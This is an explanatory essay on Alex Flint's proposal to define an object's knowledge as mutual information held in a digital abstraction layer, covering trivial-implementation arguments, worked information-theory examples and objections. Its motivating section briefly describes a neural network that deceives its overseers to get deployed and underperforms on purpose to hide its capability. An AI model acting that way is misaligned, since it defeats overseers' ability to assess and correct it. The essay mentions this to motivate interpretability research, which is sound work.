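# Trivial implementation arguments and the digital abstraction definition of knowledge

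## What it would mean for a physical object to know something

The digital abstraction definition of knowledge is a proposal for specifying, in terms of physics alone, when an object knows something about the world. Its model is the computer, where an engineer can ignore the electrons and atoms and work with zeros and ones. The proposal is to look for knowledge in digital layers like this one. Trivial implementation arguments, which are older and come from the philosophy of mind, threaten this proposal. Their conclusion is that a rock or a wall contains every such layer if we may sort its physical states into zeros and ones however we like.

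The proposal grew out of a question that Alex Flint, an independent AI safety researcher, asked in May 2021. In *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) imagines a closed physical system, one that nothing enters or leaves, and a claim that knowledge is accumulating in some region inside it. Flint asks what this claim means physically and how anybody could test it.

*Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), the first post in Flint's series, asks what it would mean for a physical system to know something, in three increasingly abstract settings. The first is a shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving about inside. The second is a snapshot of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule according to how many of their neighbours are on. The third is a list of numbers that a rule updates at each time step, where some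 of the numbers are claimed to contain knowledge. In the Game of Life version, Flint specifies that the tester has no advance information about the code in which the knowledge is written, where an agent ends and its environment begins, or the mechanism that does the computing.

Flint does not allow a definition to take "agent" or "computer" as a basic notion, though it may build up such notions along the way. He also wants it to be impossible for anything to exert goal-directed influence over the future without accumulating knowledge in the sense defined. He does not ask for a practical detector, so a definition could succeed on his terms even if no laboratory could ever apply it to a real container. The objection that nobody can measure the state of every electron therefore does not count against it.

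Flint's reasons for asking are practical and concern neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from an automatic search over very many adjustable numbers rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Developers know comparatively little about how these systems work inside, and a network may hold information that its answers do not report. Flint worries most about a network that models its own training process and could give whatever answers lead its overseers to deploy it. Questioning such a network through its ordinary inputs and outputs would not help. In a reply to a reader, Flint rules out betting as a test for the same reason, since a deceptive system might accept losses now to look less capable than it is. He would like to look directly at the internals. Alignment researchers call the task of getting a network to report information it holds but does not reveal eliciting latent knowledge,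 and nobody can say whether an attempt has succeeded without some account of what counts as knowing.

It is not obvious that such an account exists. Another reader, Chris Leong, objected under Flint's first post that a collection of particles represents knowledge only within some frame of interpretation, and that the relevant frames depend on who or what is in the surroundings. Flint granted that knowledge is relative to a goal, but asked whether there is really no objective difference between an ordinary rock arriving from space and an alien artifact that carries deep facts about the universe in a form any intelligent finder could decode. Most people will feel that there is a difference. Stating it without tacitly assuming an interpreter requires a few concepts from physics, computer science and information theory.

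### Physical states and groupings

A physical state is a complete description of a system at one moment, down to its smallest parts. David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, calls this a "maximal state". A rock may look exactly the same a second later, but its atoms have moved, so its physical state is different.

A grouping is a rule that sorts physical states into classes, each of which counts as one higher-level state. For example, "twenty degrees" is a class that contains an enormous number of arrangements of the rock's atoms. Flint describes a more useful example, a computer's memory cell, in *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, a later post in the series. Electrons can be arranged in the cell in a great many ways, and engineers sort all of these arrangements into two classes, "high" and "low".

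There are many ways to group a system's physical states into classes. Suppose a system has only four physical states, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and always cycles through them in that order, with 1 following 4. One grouping puts the odd states in class A and the even states in class B. The present class then determines the next, because A and B alternate. Another grouping puts 1 and 2 in one class and 3 and 4 in the other. Here the present class does not determine the next, because the system stays in the first class when it is in state 1 but leaves it when it is in state 2. Both are groupings, so if the first is better than the second, a further condition is needed to explain why.

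### Automata and implementation

A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a rule that determines which state follows which. The smallest interesting one has two states, A and B, and the rule that A leads to B and B leads to A, so it runs A, B, A, B forever. This automaton has no inputs, but others do. For example, an automaton that models a turnstile has the states "locked" and "unlocked", and its next state depends on whether somebody inserts a coin or pushes the bar. An automaton is a mathematical object, like a triangle, so it has no weight or location, and nothing happens to it at any particular time.

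A physical system implements an abstract computation when it carries that computation out, as a calculator does with addition. It is hard to say what makes this true of the calculator. One answer is that the calculator computes and a rock does not. Kersten (2026), in the book review *Neal G. Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini's The Physical Signature of Computation*, finds a claim like this plausible but harder to justify than one might expect. Being able to describe the calculator with a program is not enough, because scientists also write programs that simulate rivers and planetary systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* stresses that it does not follow that a river computes anything.

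The most direct account of implementation relies on a mapping, an assignment of physical states to computational states. Hilary Putnam put forward an early version in papers of the 1960s, and Peter Godfrey-Smith later named it the simple mapping account. According to this account, a physical system S performs a computation C if and only if two clauses hold:

1. There is a mapping from the states that a physical description ascribes to S to the states that C defines.
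2. Under this mapping the physical transitions mirror the computational ones. For every transition s₁ → s₂ that C specifies, whenever S is in a physical state assigned to s₁, it next enters a physical state assigned to s₂.

The first clause needs repair before it can be used. Physical descriptions usually allow more states than even an endless list could hold, such as all the temperatures between 20 and 21 degrees, while the states of a computational description would all fit on such a list. The common solution is to map classes of physical states, or only some of the physical states, to the states of the computation. So almost every claim that a physical thing implements a computation relies on a grouping of physical states, even if nobody mentions it.

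The toy system passes the test. If states 1 and 3 are assigned to A, and 2 and 4 to B, every transition of the two-state automaton has its physical counterpart. The other grouping fails because state 1 leads to state 2 and both lie in the same class. But the system still implements the automaton, because the first clause requires only that some mapping exist, however strange. The toy system also implements a four-state automaton that runs in a ring, and a single-state automaton whose state leads to itself. The worry is about systems that implement far too many computations, and few philosophers would mind a system implementing several that are so plainly related.

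The same encyclopedia article illustrates the worry with a rock that warms in the morning sun from a temperature T to T+1, T+2, and then T+3. If we assign T and T+2 to state A, and T+1 and T+3 to state B, each rise in temperature corresponds to a transition from A to B or from B to A. On the simple mapping account, the rock has therefore implemented the two-state automaton and run through A, B, A, B.

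The natural objection is that the rock only happened to do this, and that the sun caused the changes. Making this objection precise requires counterfactual claims, which are claims about what would happen in circumstances that may never come about. "If you had pressed the switch, the light would have come on" can be true even though nobody pressed the switch. The second clause of the simple mapping account makes no such claim. It contains a material conditional, which is false only if the system was in the first state and did not go on to the second. If the system was never in the first state, the conditional is true by default. For example, "whenever the rock was at 900 degrees, it next turned to gold" is true as a material conditional because the rock was never at 900 degrees.

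Chalmers holds that implementation requires more, namely what he calls a strong conditional: if the system were in state p, it would go into state q, however it came to be in p. The toy system satisfies this because state 2 always follows state 1 by stipulation. The rock does not, because if it were at temperature T in the evening, it might well cool.

### Mutual information

Implementation concerns what a system does from one moment to the next. Knowledge is about something, usually something outside the knower, and for that connection Flint turns to information theory. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a quantity X with possible values x is

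H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of the value x and the sum runs over all the values. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an uncertainty of one bit, and a ball that is equally likely to be in any of four boxes has two. The mutual information between X and a second quantity Y is the number of bits that knowing Y removes, on average, from the uncertainty about X:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

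where H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for somebody who knows Y.

Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in the left or right half of Flint's container, and a camera records the side in a memory cell. The camera is right nine times out of ten, whichever side the ball is on. Before anyone reads the cell, the uncertainty about the ball is one bit. Someone who reads "left" should assign probability 0.9 to the left side and 0.1 to the right, which leaves an uncertainty of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. Reading "right" leaves the same amount, so the mutual information between the cell and the ball is about 0.53 bits. It would be one bit for a perfect camera and zero for a camera that guessed at random.

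A camera that was wrong every time would also yield one full bit, because anyone who noticed the pattern could reverse the reading. Mutual information does not depend on how the readings encode the ball's position, which suits Flint's problem because his tester does not know how the supposed knowledge is written. However, mutual information is defined over probabilities, not single events, so it cannot be computed from one snapshot of the container with the ball on the left and the cell reading "left". The tester has to know how often each reading occurs with each ball position, or estimate this from many runs with the ball in different places.

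The choice of grouping also determines how much of the physical state's information is kept, though no grouping can add information that the state lacks. Suppose that the four-state system, when inspected, is equally likely to be in state 1 or 2 if the ball is on the left, and equally likely to be in state 3 or 4 if the ball is on the right. The physical state then carries one bit about the ball. Grouping 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 keeps the whole bit. Grouping the states into odd and even keeps none of it, since an odd state is equally likely whichever side the ball is on. Yet of these two groupings, only the odd-even one lets us predict the system's next class.

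### Why the definition needs a privileged layer

Flint identifies knowledge with the mutual information between the world and the classes of a digital abstraction layer, a grouping of an object's physical states in which the present class is enough to predict the next. The layer is meant to act as a filter. According to Flint, even a rock in orbit around the Earth gathers an enormous amount of mutual information with human affairs, because light from below leaves tiny marks on its surface, and the layer is there to keep such marks from counting as knowledge. This works only if there is a fact about which layers an object has and which it lacks. The triviality arguments, the best known of which is Putnam's of 1988, deny that there is such a fact about computations. They claim that for any automaton, a suitable grouping of a rock's physical states will make the rock implement it. The Stanford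 Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these arguments assume the simple mapping account, on which any mapping will do. If groupings can be chosen just as freely when looking for digital abstraction layers, the filter may let through the marks it was meant to stop. Whether they can depends in large part on whether "enough to predict" requires success only over the stretch of time that actually occurred, as with the rock in the morning sun, or also in cases that did not occur.

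## Knowledge as information held in a digital abstraction layer

Flint's definition in *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers* requires a grouping in which the present class is enough to predict the next. Under this definition, knowledge accumulates in a region when a layer within it meets this condition and the mutual information between the layer's classes and the physical state of the whole system rises over time.

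To write this formally, let T be the physical law that takes each physical state s to the state T(s) that follows it, and let g be the function that takes each physical state to its class. The grouping g is a layer if there is a rule F on classes such that

g(T(s)) = F(g(s)) for every physical state s.

On the left, we let the physics run for one step and then look up the class of the resulting state. On the right, we look up the class first and then apply F to it, without using the physical state again. Both procedures must always give the same class. Such an F exists exactly when no two physical states in the same class lead to different classes, so one pair that does is enough to show that a grouping is not a layer.

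Flint does not specify whether "every" includes physical states that the system never enters. The calculations below assume it does. Even under this assumption, some groupings pass too easily. A grouping with a single class for everything always passes, though it holds no information. A grouping that gives each physical state its own class passes whenever the physics is deterministic, which is an early sign of the problems that arbitrary groupings cause.

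If R is the physical state of the region and W that of the wider system, the region's knowledge is

K = I(g(R); W).

Taken literally, W includes the region itself, which causes a difficulty about self-knowledge. But when Flint applies the definition to a computer, he compares the computer's classes with its environment, so from here on W means the region's surroundings.

### How engineers build a layer

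Flint's main example is a computer's memory, whose cells engineers sort into "high" and "low". Anyone who knew the class of every memory cell and register (the small stores inside the processor) would know which instruction comes next, and could use it to work out the next set of classes. Most other groupings of the same electrons allow no such prediction. If somebody sorted the cells by whether they contain an even or an odd number of electrons, a single electron leaking away would change a cell's class, and nobody could predict that change from the old classes.

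Engineers make "high" and "low" form a layer by setting voltage thresholds, since physics alone does not guarantee it. In the five-volt TTL (transistor–transistor logic) family, for example, a chip that sends a zero must keep its output at or below 0.4 volts, and a chip that sends a one must keep it at or above 2.4 volts. The receiving chip must treat anything up to 0.8 volts as a zero and anything from 2.0 volts upwards as a one. The difference between the output and input limits, called the noise margin, is 0.4 volts for both zeros and ones.

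An inverter is a chip that turns zeros into ones and ones into zeros. If a zero leaves another chip at 0.4 volts and picks up 0.3 volts of interference on the wire, it arrives at 0.7 volts. That still counts as a zero, so the inverter outputs a one of at least 2.4 volts. An input of 0.1 volts would also produce a one, so two physical states in the same class lead to the same next class, as the layer condition requires. The inverter also removes the interference, because it generates a new voltage within the sender's limits. If each chip passed on the voltage it received, another 0.3 volts of interference would bring the signal to 1.0 volts, and the next chip's response would be unpredictable.

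Voltages between 0.8 and 2.0 volts belong to neither class, so g sorts only some of the physical states. The condition must therefore also require that a state with a class lead to another state with a class. A signal crosses the gap whenever a bit changes, so engineers use a clock, which makes the circuits sample their inputs only after the voltages have had time to settle. The "next" state is then the state at the next tick. In the most common kind of memory chip, charge also leaks away, so the layer lasts only while powered circuitry keeps reading and rewriting every cell, typically every 64 milliseconds, before a high cell can drift into the gap.

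### DNA and the Game of Life

Flint also finds a digital abstraction layer in DNA. The physical states are the possible arrangements of a few atoms, and the classes are the four bases, adenine, cytosine, guanine and thymine. Flint leaves out arrangements that form none of these molecules, much as engineers leave out the voltages in the gap. With four classes, each base holds two bits, far fewer than it would take to specify the position of every atom.

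Flint does not spell out the rule F for DNA, but DNA copying provides one. Adenine pairs with thymine and cytosine with guanine, so the class of a base on the old strand determines the class of its partner on the new strand, whatever the exact positions of the atoms. Cells make roughly one uncorrected error per billion bases, so the rule almost always holds. Flint wants the definition to cover the information a genome holds about the environment of an organism's ancestors. To compute that information, the tester has to set W to the ancestral environment and compare the genomes that would have evolved in different environments.

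In the Game of Life anyone can write down F exactly. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. Enthusiasts have built an enormous pattern that runs a second, larger Game of Life inside the first. Each large cell is a region of many thousands of small cells, and moving patterns carry signals from one region to the next. If we sort the arrangements of small cells by which large cells are on, the present class determines the next, and F is the rule of Life over again. One step of the large game takes many steps of the small one, so "next" here means after some fixed number n of small steps:

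g(Tⁿ(s)) = F(g(s)).

This works only on boards where somebody has laid out the construction. On a random board the large regions do nothing of the kind.

Flint's example of a grouping that fails sorts boards by whether each row contains an even or an odd number of cells that are on. Two small patterns show why it fails. The first is a square of four cells that are on, two in one row and two directly beneath them. Each cell in the square has three neighbours that are on, and no cell outside it has more than two, so the square stays as it is and every row stays even. The second pattern is the same square with the lower pair moved one place to the right. Both rows still contain two cells that are on, so this board is in the same class as the first. But one step later each of these rows contains three, which is odd. Two boards in the same class have led to different classes, so no F exists.

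### A toy case

We can check every possible grouping in a very small system. Suppose the region contains three bits, a, b and c, giving it eight physical states. The bit a keeps its value, while heat randomly resets b and c at every step. The surroundings contain one bit, e, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and does not change. Before the first step, a copied e with a 10 per cent chance of error, whether e was 0 or 1.

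Grouping the states by the value of a gives a layer, because the next value of a equals its current value regardless of b and c. The layer holds roughly 0.53 bits of information about e, like the unreliable camera in Flint's container.

Grouping by the value of b does not give a layer, because the next value of b is a coin toss. Grouping by whether the number of ones among the three bits is even or odd does not give one either, because from the state 000 the system may stay at 000, which is even, or move to 001, which is odd. Of the 4,140 ways to sort eight states into classes, only two are layers. From any state the system can move to any of the four states with the same value of a, so a layer has to keep those four in one class. That leaves the grouping by a and the grouping that puts all eight in one class, which holds no information. Flint does not say which layer to use when a region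 has several. The obvious choice is the one that holds the most information, which for this region is the grouping by a, with 0.53 bits.

### What the condition should keep out

Light leaves marks on a computer's metal case just as it does on a rock in orbit. A photon that strikes the case may excite an electron or break a chemical bond. Without the layer condition, the case might therefore count as knowing as much about the ball as the computer with the camera. Flint wants to exclude such traces because they are hard to retrieve and nothing acts on them.

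The toy region shows how the layer condition helps. Suppose a stray photon sets b equal to e at the start, without error. The region's physical state now holds a full bit about e, all of it in b. But grouping states by b does not give a layer, so the region's knowledge is still the 0.53 bits in a. One step later, heat has erased the information in b, but a still holds its 0.53 bits. A lasting mark is a harder case, because its current state perfectly predicts its next state.

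Suppose the photon flips b if e is 1 and leaves it unchanged if e is 0. If b was equally likely to be 0 or 1 beforehand, its final value gives no information about e to anyone who does not know its initial value. The layer condition therefore matters only for surfaces whose earlier state the tester knows at least in part.

The commenter duck_master disagreed with excluding such traces, arguing under Flint's opening post that what an object knows depends on the level at which we consider it. On this view, the rock in orbit holds knowledge of human affairs when considered as a quantum object, since somebody who examined it for long enough could extract that knowledge, but not when considered as an object of visible size. Flint accepted that the information is there, but replied that he wants to know what an AI system can act on. He would be less worried to learn that his robot vacuum cleaner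 had stored some videos of people than that it had worked out sophisticated knowledge of human psychology, even if that knowledge could be worked out from the videos.

This reply sets a standard that digital layers do not always meet. A disk might hold a file encrypted with a 128-bit key that nobody has any longer. If the file's contents were uncertain by a million bits beforehand, the encrypted version has at least 999,872 bits of mutual information with them, because an unknown key can hide no more than its own 128 bits. The disk is an excellent digital layer, but no computer could extract this information in any reasonable time. duck_master made a similar point with a computer that stores only cryptographic hashes of what it observes, which are scrambled summaries that nobody can feasibly reverse. A layer makes information durable and lets coarse instruments read the classes, but being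 able to read the classes does not guarantee being able to use the information they hold. Flint himself calls layers one way to think about what makes information useful and accessible, and doubts whether they have any fundamental connection with knowledge.

### Systems that take inputs

The toy case left out the moment when a copied e. The omission matters because a region that meets the layer condition exactly as stated can never gain knowledge of a fixed fact, such as where the ball is. If the next class always depends on the present class alone, every later class is a function of the first, and a function of a quantity cannot carry more information about the fact than the quantity itself does.

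This problem arises for Flint's computer with a camera. Flint argues that the computer's present classes determine its next classes because they determine the next instruction. This holds for an instruction that adds two numbers, but not for one that stores the latest camera reading, because the memory's contents then depend on the light in the room.

The remedy is to let F take an input. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, a report on the design of robot controllers, describe a machine by an initial value and a next-state function, which computes the next internal value from the present input and the present internal value. Applied to layers, the condition becomes

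g(T(s, u)) = F(g(s), k(u)),

where u is the physical state of whatever reaches the region from outside and k sorts such states into input classes, for instance "pixel bright" and "pixel dark". To predict the next class, one has to know the present class and the class of the input, but the physical details of neither.

In the toy case, the inputs could be "hold", "0" and "1". On "hold", a keeps its value, and on "0" or "1" it takes that value. The 10 per cent error now occurs in the sensor that turns e into an input, so the layer follows its rule perfectly even though what it holds about the world is unreliable. Knowledge can also accumulate. If the region has three stable bits instead of one, and each stores a separate reading of e with its own independent 10 per cent error, the layer holds 0.53 bits of information about e after one reading, 0.74 after two and 0.86 after three.

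Once inputs are allowed, F can ignore the present class altogether, as it does for a mirror, where the pattern of arriving light determines the pattern on the surface. A mirror would then have a layer with plenty of information about the room. Requiring the region to keep its class when nothing arrives would rule out the mirror, but Flint does not discuss the case. Somebody also has to choose a second grouping, k, for the inputs, which leaves more room for arbitrary choices than the original condition did.

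### Layers that hold only approximately

No real memory always meets the condition, because cosmic rays flip bits and cells wear out. A tolerant version allows a small probability of error ε. Whenever the system is in a class h, its next class must be F(h) with probability at least 1 − ε. This must hold for each class separately, because failures in a class that the system seldom enters would barely affect an average.

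Flint's phrase that one can understand the transitions "without knowing the underlying low-level configurations" suggests a looser reading, on which a grouping is a layer if knowing the physical state would not improve anyone's prediction of the next class. This reading would admit b again, because the next value of b is a coin toss whether one knows the physical state or only the present value of b. But b is where the stray photon left its trace. To exclude such traces, the definition must require that the prediction succeed, and not only that it can't be improved.

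Small errors add up. If the stable bit a starts with 0.53 bits of information about e and flips with a probability of one in a thousand at each step, it holds about 0.34 bits after 100 steps and less than 0.01 after 1,000. Whether a layer is good enough therefore depends on how long the information has to last.

It also depends on the size of the layer. If each of a billion cells independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing at each step, the probability that they all work correctly at a given step is only about 37 per cent. A fixed tolerance for the whole layer would disqualify this memory even though each cell is extremely reliable. Applying the tolerance to each cell would be more sensible, but it requires deciding what counts as a cell.

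### Knowledge ascribed to machine states

In *The Synthesis Of Digital Machines With Probable Epistemic Properties*, Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) defined a machine's knowledge by how its states correlate with those of its environment, as Flint later did. They were responding to a common view in AI research that a machine knows a fact if it stores a formula expressing that fact or can derive one. On their account, the machine needs no such formula.

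Rosenschein and Kaelbling give an exact definition in the later report. An internal location x, such as a register, carries the information that p is true if p is true at every moment when x has its present value, in every history that the laws governing the machine and its environment allow. For example, a location might hold a pair of numbers about a man called Fred. The pair [1, 14] means that Fred is at least 14 years old, while [0, 14] means nothing, because the leading zero cancels the claim. If the machine combines [1, 14] with [1, 16] from another source, it keeps the larger number. The location then carries the information that Fred is at least 16, though it contains no sentence about his age.

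In the toy case, the 10 per cent error means there are possible histories in which a is 1 and e is 0. By Rosenschein and Kaelbling's definition, a therefore never carries the information that e is 1, whereas Flint's definition gives 0.53 bits. Suppose instead that the sensor misses 10 per cent of the ones but never raises a false alarm. Now a carries the information that e is 1 whenever a is 1, but when a is 0, e could be either 0 or 1. Flint's definition averages over both cases and gives about 0.76 bits.

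Knowledge under their definition obeys a logic known as S5, which has consequences that sound odd for a register. In S5, a knower knows everything that follows from what it knows and, whenever it does not know something, knows that it does not. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, studied the same kind of knowledge, which an observer ascribes to a system from outside, and found that its properties depend in subtle ways on assumptions about the system, such as whether it is deterministic.

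Rosenschein and a visiting student, Michal Irani, later extended the theory to probabilities, which do not combine the way certainties do. If one component is certain of p and another is certain of q, the machine as a whole is certain of both. But if one cell in the toy region reads 1, the probability that e is 1 is 90 per cent. If two further cells read 0, it falls to 10 per cent. Rosenschein and Irani had the designer state bounds on these probabilities in advance. Mutual information avoids the problem because adding a cell never lowers the total, but it is an average over all the readings that might have occurred.

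The most basic difference is where the states come from. Rosenschein and Kaelbling were building machines, so they could take the list of locations and values as given, and they held that a machine's symbols matter because they mean something to the designer. Their definition applies equally to actual physical states, so an atom in the computer's case could carry information about the ball if the two were perfectly correlated. The definition does not exclude such stray traces because designers do not need it to. Flint does not assume a designer, so he has to use the physics to exclude them.

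### Dretske's digital form

The word "digital" can also be confused with the philosopher Fred Dretske's use of it. Dretske (1983), in *Knowledge and the flow of information*, characterises knowledge as belief produced by information. He holds that perception takes in information in analog form and that further processing then selects from it. In his sense, a signal carries a fact in digital form if it carries no more specific information about the thing in question. The sentence "the cup has coffee in it" carries that fact in digital form, while a photograph of the cup carries it in analog form because it also shows how much coffee there is and how dark it is.

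Dretske's distinction is about how specific a signal is, and Flint's layer condition is about how a system changes over time. Whether a signal is digital in Dretske's sense does not determine whether it is in a digital abstraction layer, or vice versa. A photograph on a memory card is in such a layer but carries the fact about the coffee in analog form. The spoken sentence carries that fact in digital form, but its sounds do not form a layer because the present word does not determine the next one.

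The two accounts also disagree about error. For Dretske, a signal carries the information that something is the case only if the probability that it is the case, given the signal, is 1. By this standard the toy bit does not carry the information that e is 1, and the memory cell could not know it anyway, because it has no beliefs. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought the demand for certainty was a mistake, but not one fatal to Dretske's general plan. Real sensors and memories make errors, so a definition that Flint could apply to them has to allow for probabilities below 1.

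## Data recorders, self-knowledge and stable traces

Even if everybody agreed on which layers an object has, the definition would still give answers that Flint could not accept. Suppose a computer saves every image from its camera and does nothing else with them. Its memory is an ordinary digital layer with inputs. A second computer builds a model of its surroundings from the same images, then deletes the images. In *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, Flint finds it reasonable to say that the first computer gains some knowledge, but strange to say that replacing the images with the model always means a net loss of knowledge.

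### Why processing never raises the score

Suppose a house has three rooms, each equally likely to be occupied or empty, independently of the others. A camera correctly records the state of each room in a separate memory cell, so the three cells hold three bits about the house. A computer with a copy of this record works out whether most of the rooms are occupied, stores the answer in one cell and erases the rest. The answer is "yes" in four of the eight equally likely cases, so the cell holds one bit. By Flint's definition, this computer knows two bits less than the recorder.

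This is an instance of the data-processing inequality. Let D be the recorded data, C the conclusion and W the surroundings, as before. The inequality applies when C depends on W only through D, so that somebody who already knew D would learn nothing more about W from C. Xie, in *Lecture 4*, of a course on information theory, proves it by splitting the same quantity in two ways:

I(W; D, C) = I(W; D) + I(W; C | D)

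I(W; D, C) = I(W; C) + I(W; D | C)

Here I(W; C | D) is the number of bits that C adds about W, on average, for somebody who already knows D. By assumption this is zero, so

I(W; D) = I(W; C) + I(W; D | C).

The last term cannot be negative, so I(W; C) is at most I(W; D). In the house example, the last term is the two bits the computer erased.

A defender of the definition might reply that the two lost bits concern details that don't matter. If W is only the question whether most rooms are occupied, the record and the conclusion both hold one bit, so the recorder no longer has more knowledge than the computer. But it has more again as soon as the sensors make errors. The region with three unreliable readings of the single fact e holds 0.86 bits about it. If the computer replaces them with a majority vote, the vote is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time and holds 0.82 bits. The vote loses information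 because it doesn't record whether the readings were unanimous. Three matching readings are wrong about once in 730 cases, whereas a two-to-one majority is wrong once in ten.

Some summaries lose none of the information about e. The number of ones among the three readings holds all 0.86 bits, because the order of the readings is irrelevant to e. Xie similarly notes that the number of heads in a series of coin tosses contains everything the tosses reveal about the coin's bias. So exchanging data for a model need not reduce mutual information, as Flint's wording suggests, but it can never increase it. Keeping both does not increase it either, since the data and model together hold exactly as much as the data alone.

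The result is strangest when the processing is hard. Suppose somebody chooses two large primes and gives a computer only their product, and the computer spends a month finding the primes. The product already determined them, so the month's work adds no mutual information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) treats the rule behind this as an apparent paradox that arises when a measure of information ignores the limits on a reader's computing time.

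A commenter under Flint's post made the objection more general, saying that the definition misses how computation turns information into something more valuable, and that making a good abstraction requires throwing some information away. Flint agreed. One could defend the recorder's high score by arguing that it does know more, since somebody with all the images could answer more questions than somebody with only the model. That defense would not explain why, under the definition, working something out never counts as coming to know it.

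Dividing the information by the number of cells that hold it would not fully solve the problem. The majority vote would then score 0.82 bits per cell and the three readings about 0.29, but the perfect record of the three rooms would tie with the one-bit conclusion at one bit per cell. A single cell that tracked a light switch would also score higher than a library, because ordinary text is repetitive and so holds less than one bit per cell.

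A conclusion can hold more information than the images alone if the computer combines them with something it already had. For example, a robot might not be able to work out which room it is in from an image of a blue door, but it could if it also had a stored floor plan. The inequality still holds once D includes the floor plan. The region as a whole has to take something in to gain mutual information with its surroundings.

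### Self-knowledge

Flint wanted the definition to cover what a system learns about itself. His example is a computer that uses an electron microscope to build up a circuit diagram of its own processor. He wanted to exclude the trivial sense in which a rock is "a perfect map of itself" because its physical state fully specifies its physical state. He proposed that a thing gains self-knowledge when the mutual information between its classes and its own physical states rises over time.

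Another commenter pointed out that the class is a function of the physical state. Somebody who knows the physical state therefore has no uncertainty left about the class, and the mutual information is

I(g(R); R) = H(g(R)) − H(g(R) | R) = H(g(R)).

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* gives the general rule that the mutual information between two quantities is at most the smaller of their entropies, and equals it exactly when one quantity is a function of the other. The quantity Flint proposed to call self-knowledge is therefore only the entropy of the layer, which measures how unpredictable its classes are. Flint replied that he had thought digital layers solved the problem of self-knowledge and now saw that they did not.

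The resulting scores are perverse. A computer that stores a perfect circuit diagram of its own processor scores zero if the processor is the same in every run of the experiment, because the diagram is then also the same in every run and has no entropy. A computer that fills a thousand memory cells with coin tosses scores 1,000 bits.

The same flaw affects knowledge of the outside world if W includes the region itself, as it does in Flint's wording. The state of the whole then determines the class, so the mutual information again equals the entropy of the layer. The camera that is right about the ball's side nine times out of ten and a camera that guesses at random would both score one bit, because each reads "left" half the time. Comparing the region only with its surroundings gives the first camera 0.53 bits and the second zero, but it leaves the definition with no account of self-knowledge.

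We could divide the computer into parts and measure how much the memory's classes reveal about the processor. The coin tosses would then score zero, and the diagram would score well if the processors differed from run to run. But this test requires someone to choose where to divide the computer, and Flint's tester is not supposed to know in advance where anything inside the region begins or ends. Rocks also score well on this test. Quartz crystals grow in left-handed and right-handed forms. If the two forms are equally common, each half of a crystal with a single form throughout holds one bit of information about the other half. The halves match because of how the crystal grew, without any measurement, and they stay matched as long as the crystal lasts.

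### Traces that last

Two further problems do not appear in Flint's post. The first concerns lasting marks, such as the form of the crystal. In the toy region, the layer condition excluded the stray photon's mark only because heat reset the bit b at the next step. If b is instead stable and only c is random, the photon sets b equal to e without error, and b keeps that value.

Grouping the region's states by b now gives a layer, because the present class predicts the next class perfectly, with F as the rule "stay the same". With a and b both stable, 15 of the 4,140 possible groupings are layers, compared with two before. The most informative of them hold the full bit about e, while the camera's own record in a holds only 0.53 bits. Under a definition that uses the most informative layer, a stray mark would therefore have nearly doubled what the region knows.

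Footprints in dried mud, tree rings and scratches on a boulder have the same structure. They stay as they are, so they meet the layer condition, and they often carry a lot of information about what caused them. This would not be a problem for Dretske, who says in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) that tracks in the snow carry information about the animals in the woods whether or not anybody knows how to extract it. But he also asks what makes persons, and not television sets, sources of meaning, and for him knowledge also requires belief. Under Flint's definition, which has no second requirement, a footprint that carries information in a layer has knowledge.

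Perhaps we should accept this result for footprints. Flint already counts a genome as knowing about its ancestors' environment, and a tracker can read a footprint at a glance. But the same reasoning also lets in marks that are much harder to read. Cosmic rays leave trails of damage in meteorite crystals. These trails can last for millions of years, and laboratories often have to etch the crystals with acid to make the trails visible under a microscope. Flint wanted to exclude just this sort of imprint, yet the trails meet the layer condition because they last.

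Excluding layers whose rule is "stay the same" would remove too much, since a printed map, an archived disk and a strand of DNA between copyings all just stay the same. The exclusion is also easy to get around. If the region contains a ticking clock as well as the footprint, and each class specifies both the footprint and the position of the clock's hands, then the class changes at every tick by a valid rule and still contains the information in the footprint. Lasting parts like the footprint matter in arguments about computation too, where Chalmers calls them dials.

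### One class for every physical state

The second problem arises from the finest possible grouping, which puts each physical state in its own class. In a closed deterministic system, this grouping is always a layer, and its rule F is the physical law T.

In the four-state system from the opening section, the grouping that kept the bit about the ball was not a layer, and the odd-even layer lost the bit. There are 15 ways to group the four states, but only three are layers. The only one that holds any information about the ball puts each state in its own class, and it keeps the whole bit.

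The finest grouping discards nothing, so I(g(R); W) = I(R; W), as MIT OpenCourseWare shows for any one-to-one function. If a region knows whatever its most informative layer holds, the definition reduces in this case to the mutual information between the region's physical state R and its surroundings W, which is the measure the layer condition was supposed to improve on.

The problem remains even though real regions are open to light and heat. If the input grouping k is also as fine as possible, the present class and the input class determine the next class in any region with deterministic physics.

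Heat does not reliably erase a mark either. In the toy region, "random" stands for the motions of atoms that the three bits leave out. Suppose the region includes those atoms, is sealed off after the photon arrives, and obeys classical mechanics. Each physical state then has only one possible predecessor and one successor, so different states never merge. The photon's mark spreads into the atoms' motions, and the finest grouping keeps all its information while the region stays sealed. If the physics is irreducibly random, the finest grouping fails because the next physical state is unpredictable, but lasting traces still pass.

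Requiring an abstraction to leave something out would exclude the finest grouping, but it would still allow a grouping that is almost as fine. If the clock in the region affects nothing else, a grouping that ignores the clock and distinguishes every other detail is still a layer. A more effective requirement would be that small disturbances leave the class unchanged, as noise margins ensure in a computer chip. The finest grouping would fail this test because moving one atom changes the class, but a footprint would pass, since it survives the loss of many grains of mud. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as a small disturbance.

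### What regrouping cannot do

There is a limit to the damage that arbitrary groupings can do. For every grouping g, however contrived,

I(g(R); W) ≤ I(R; W).

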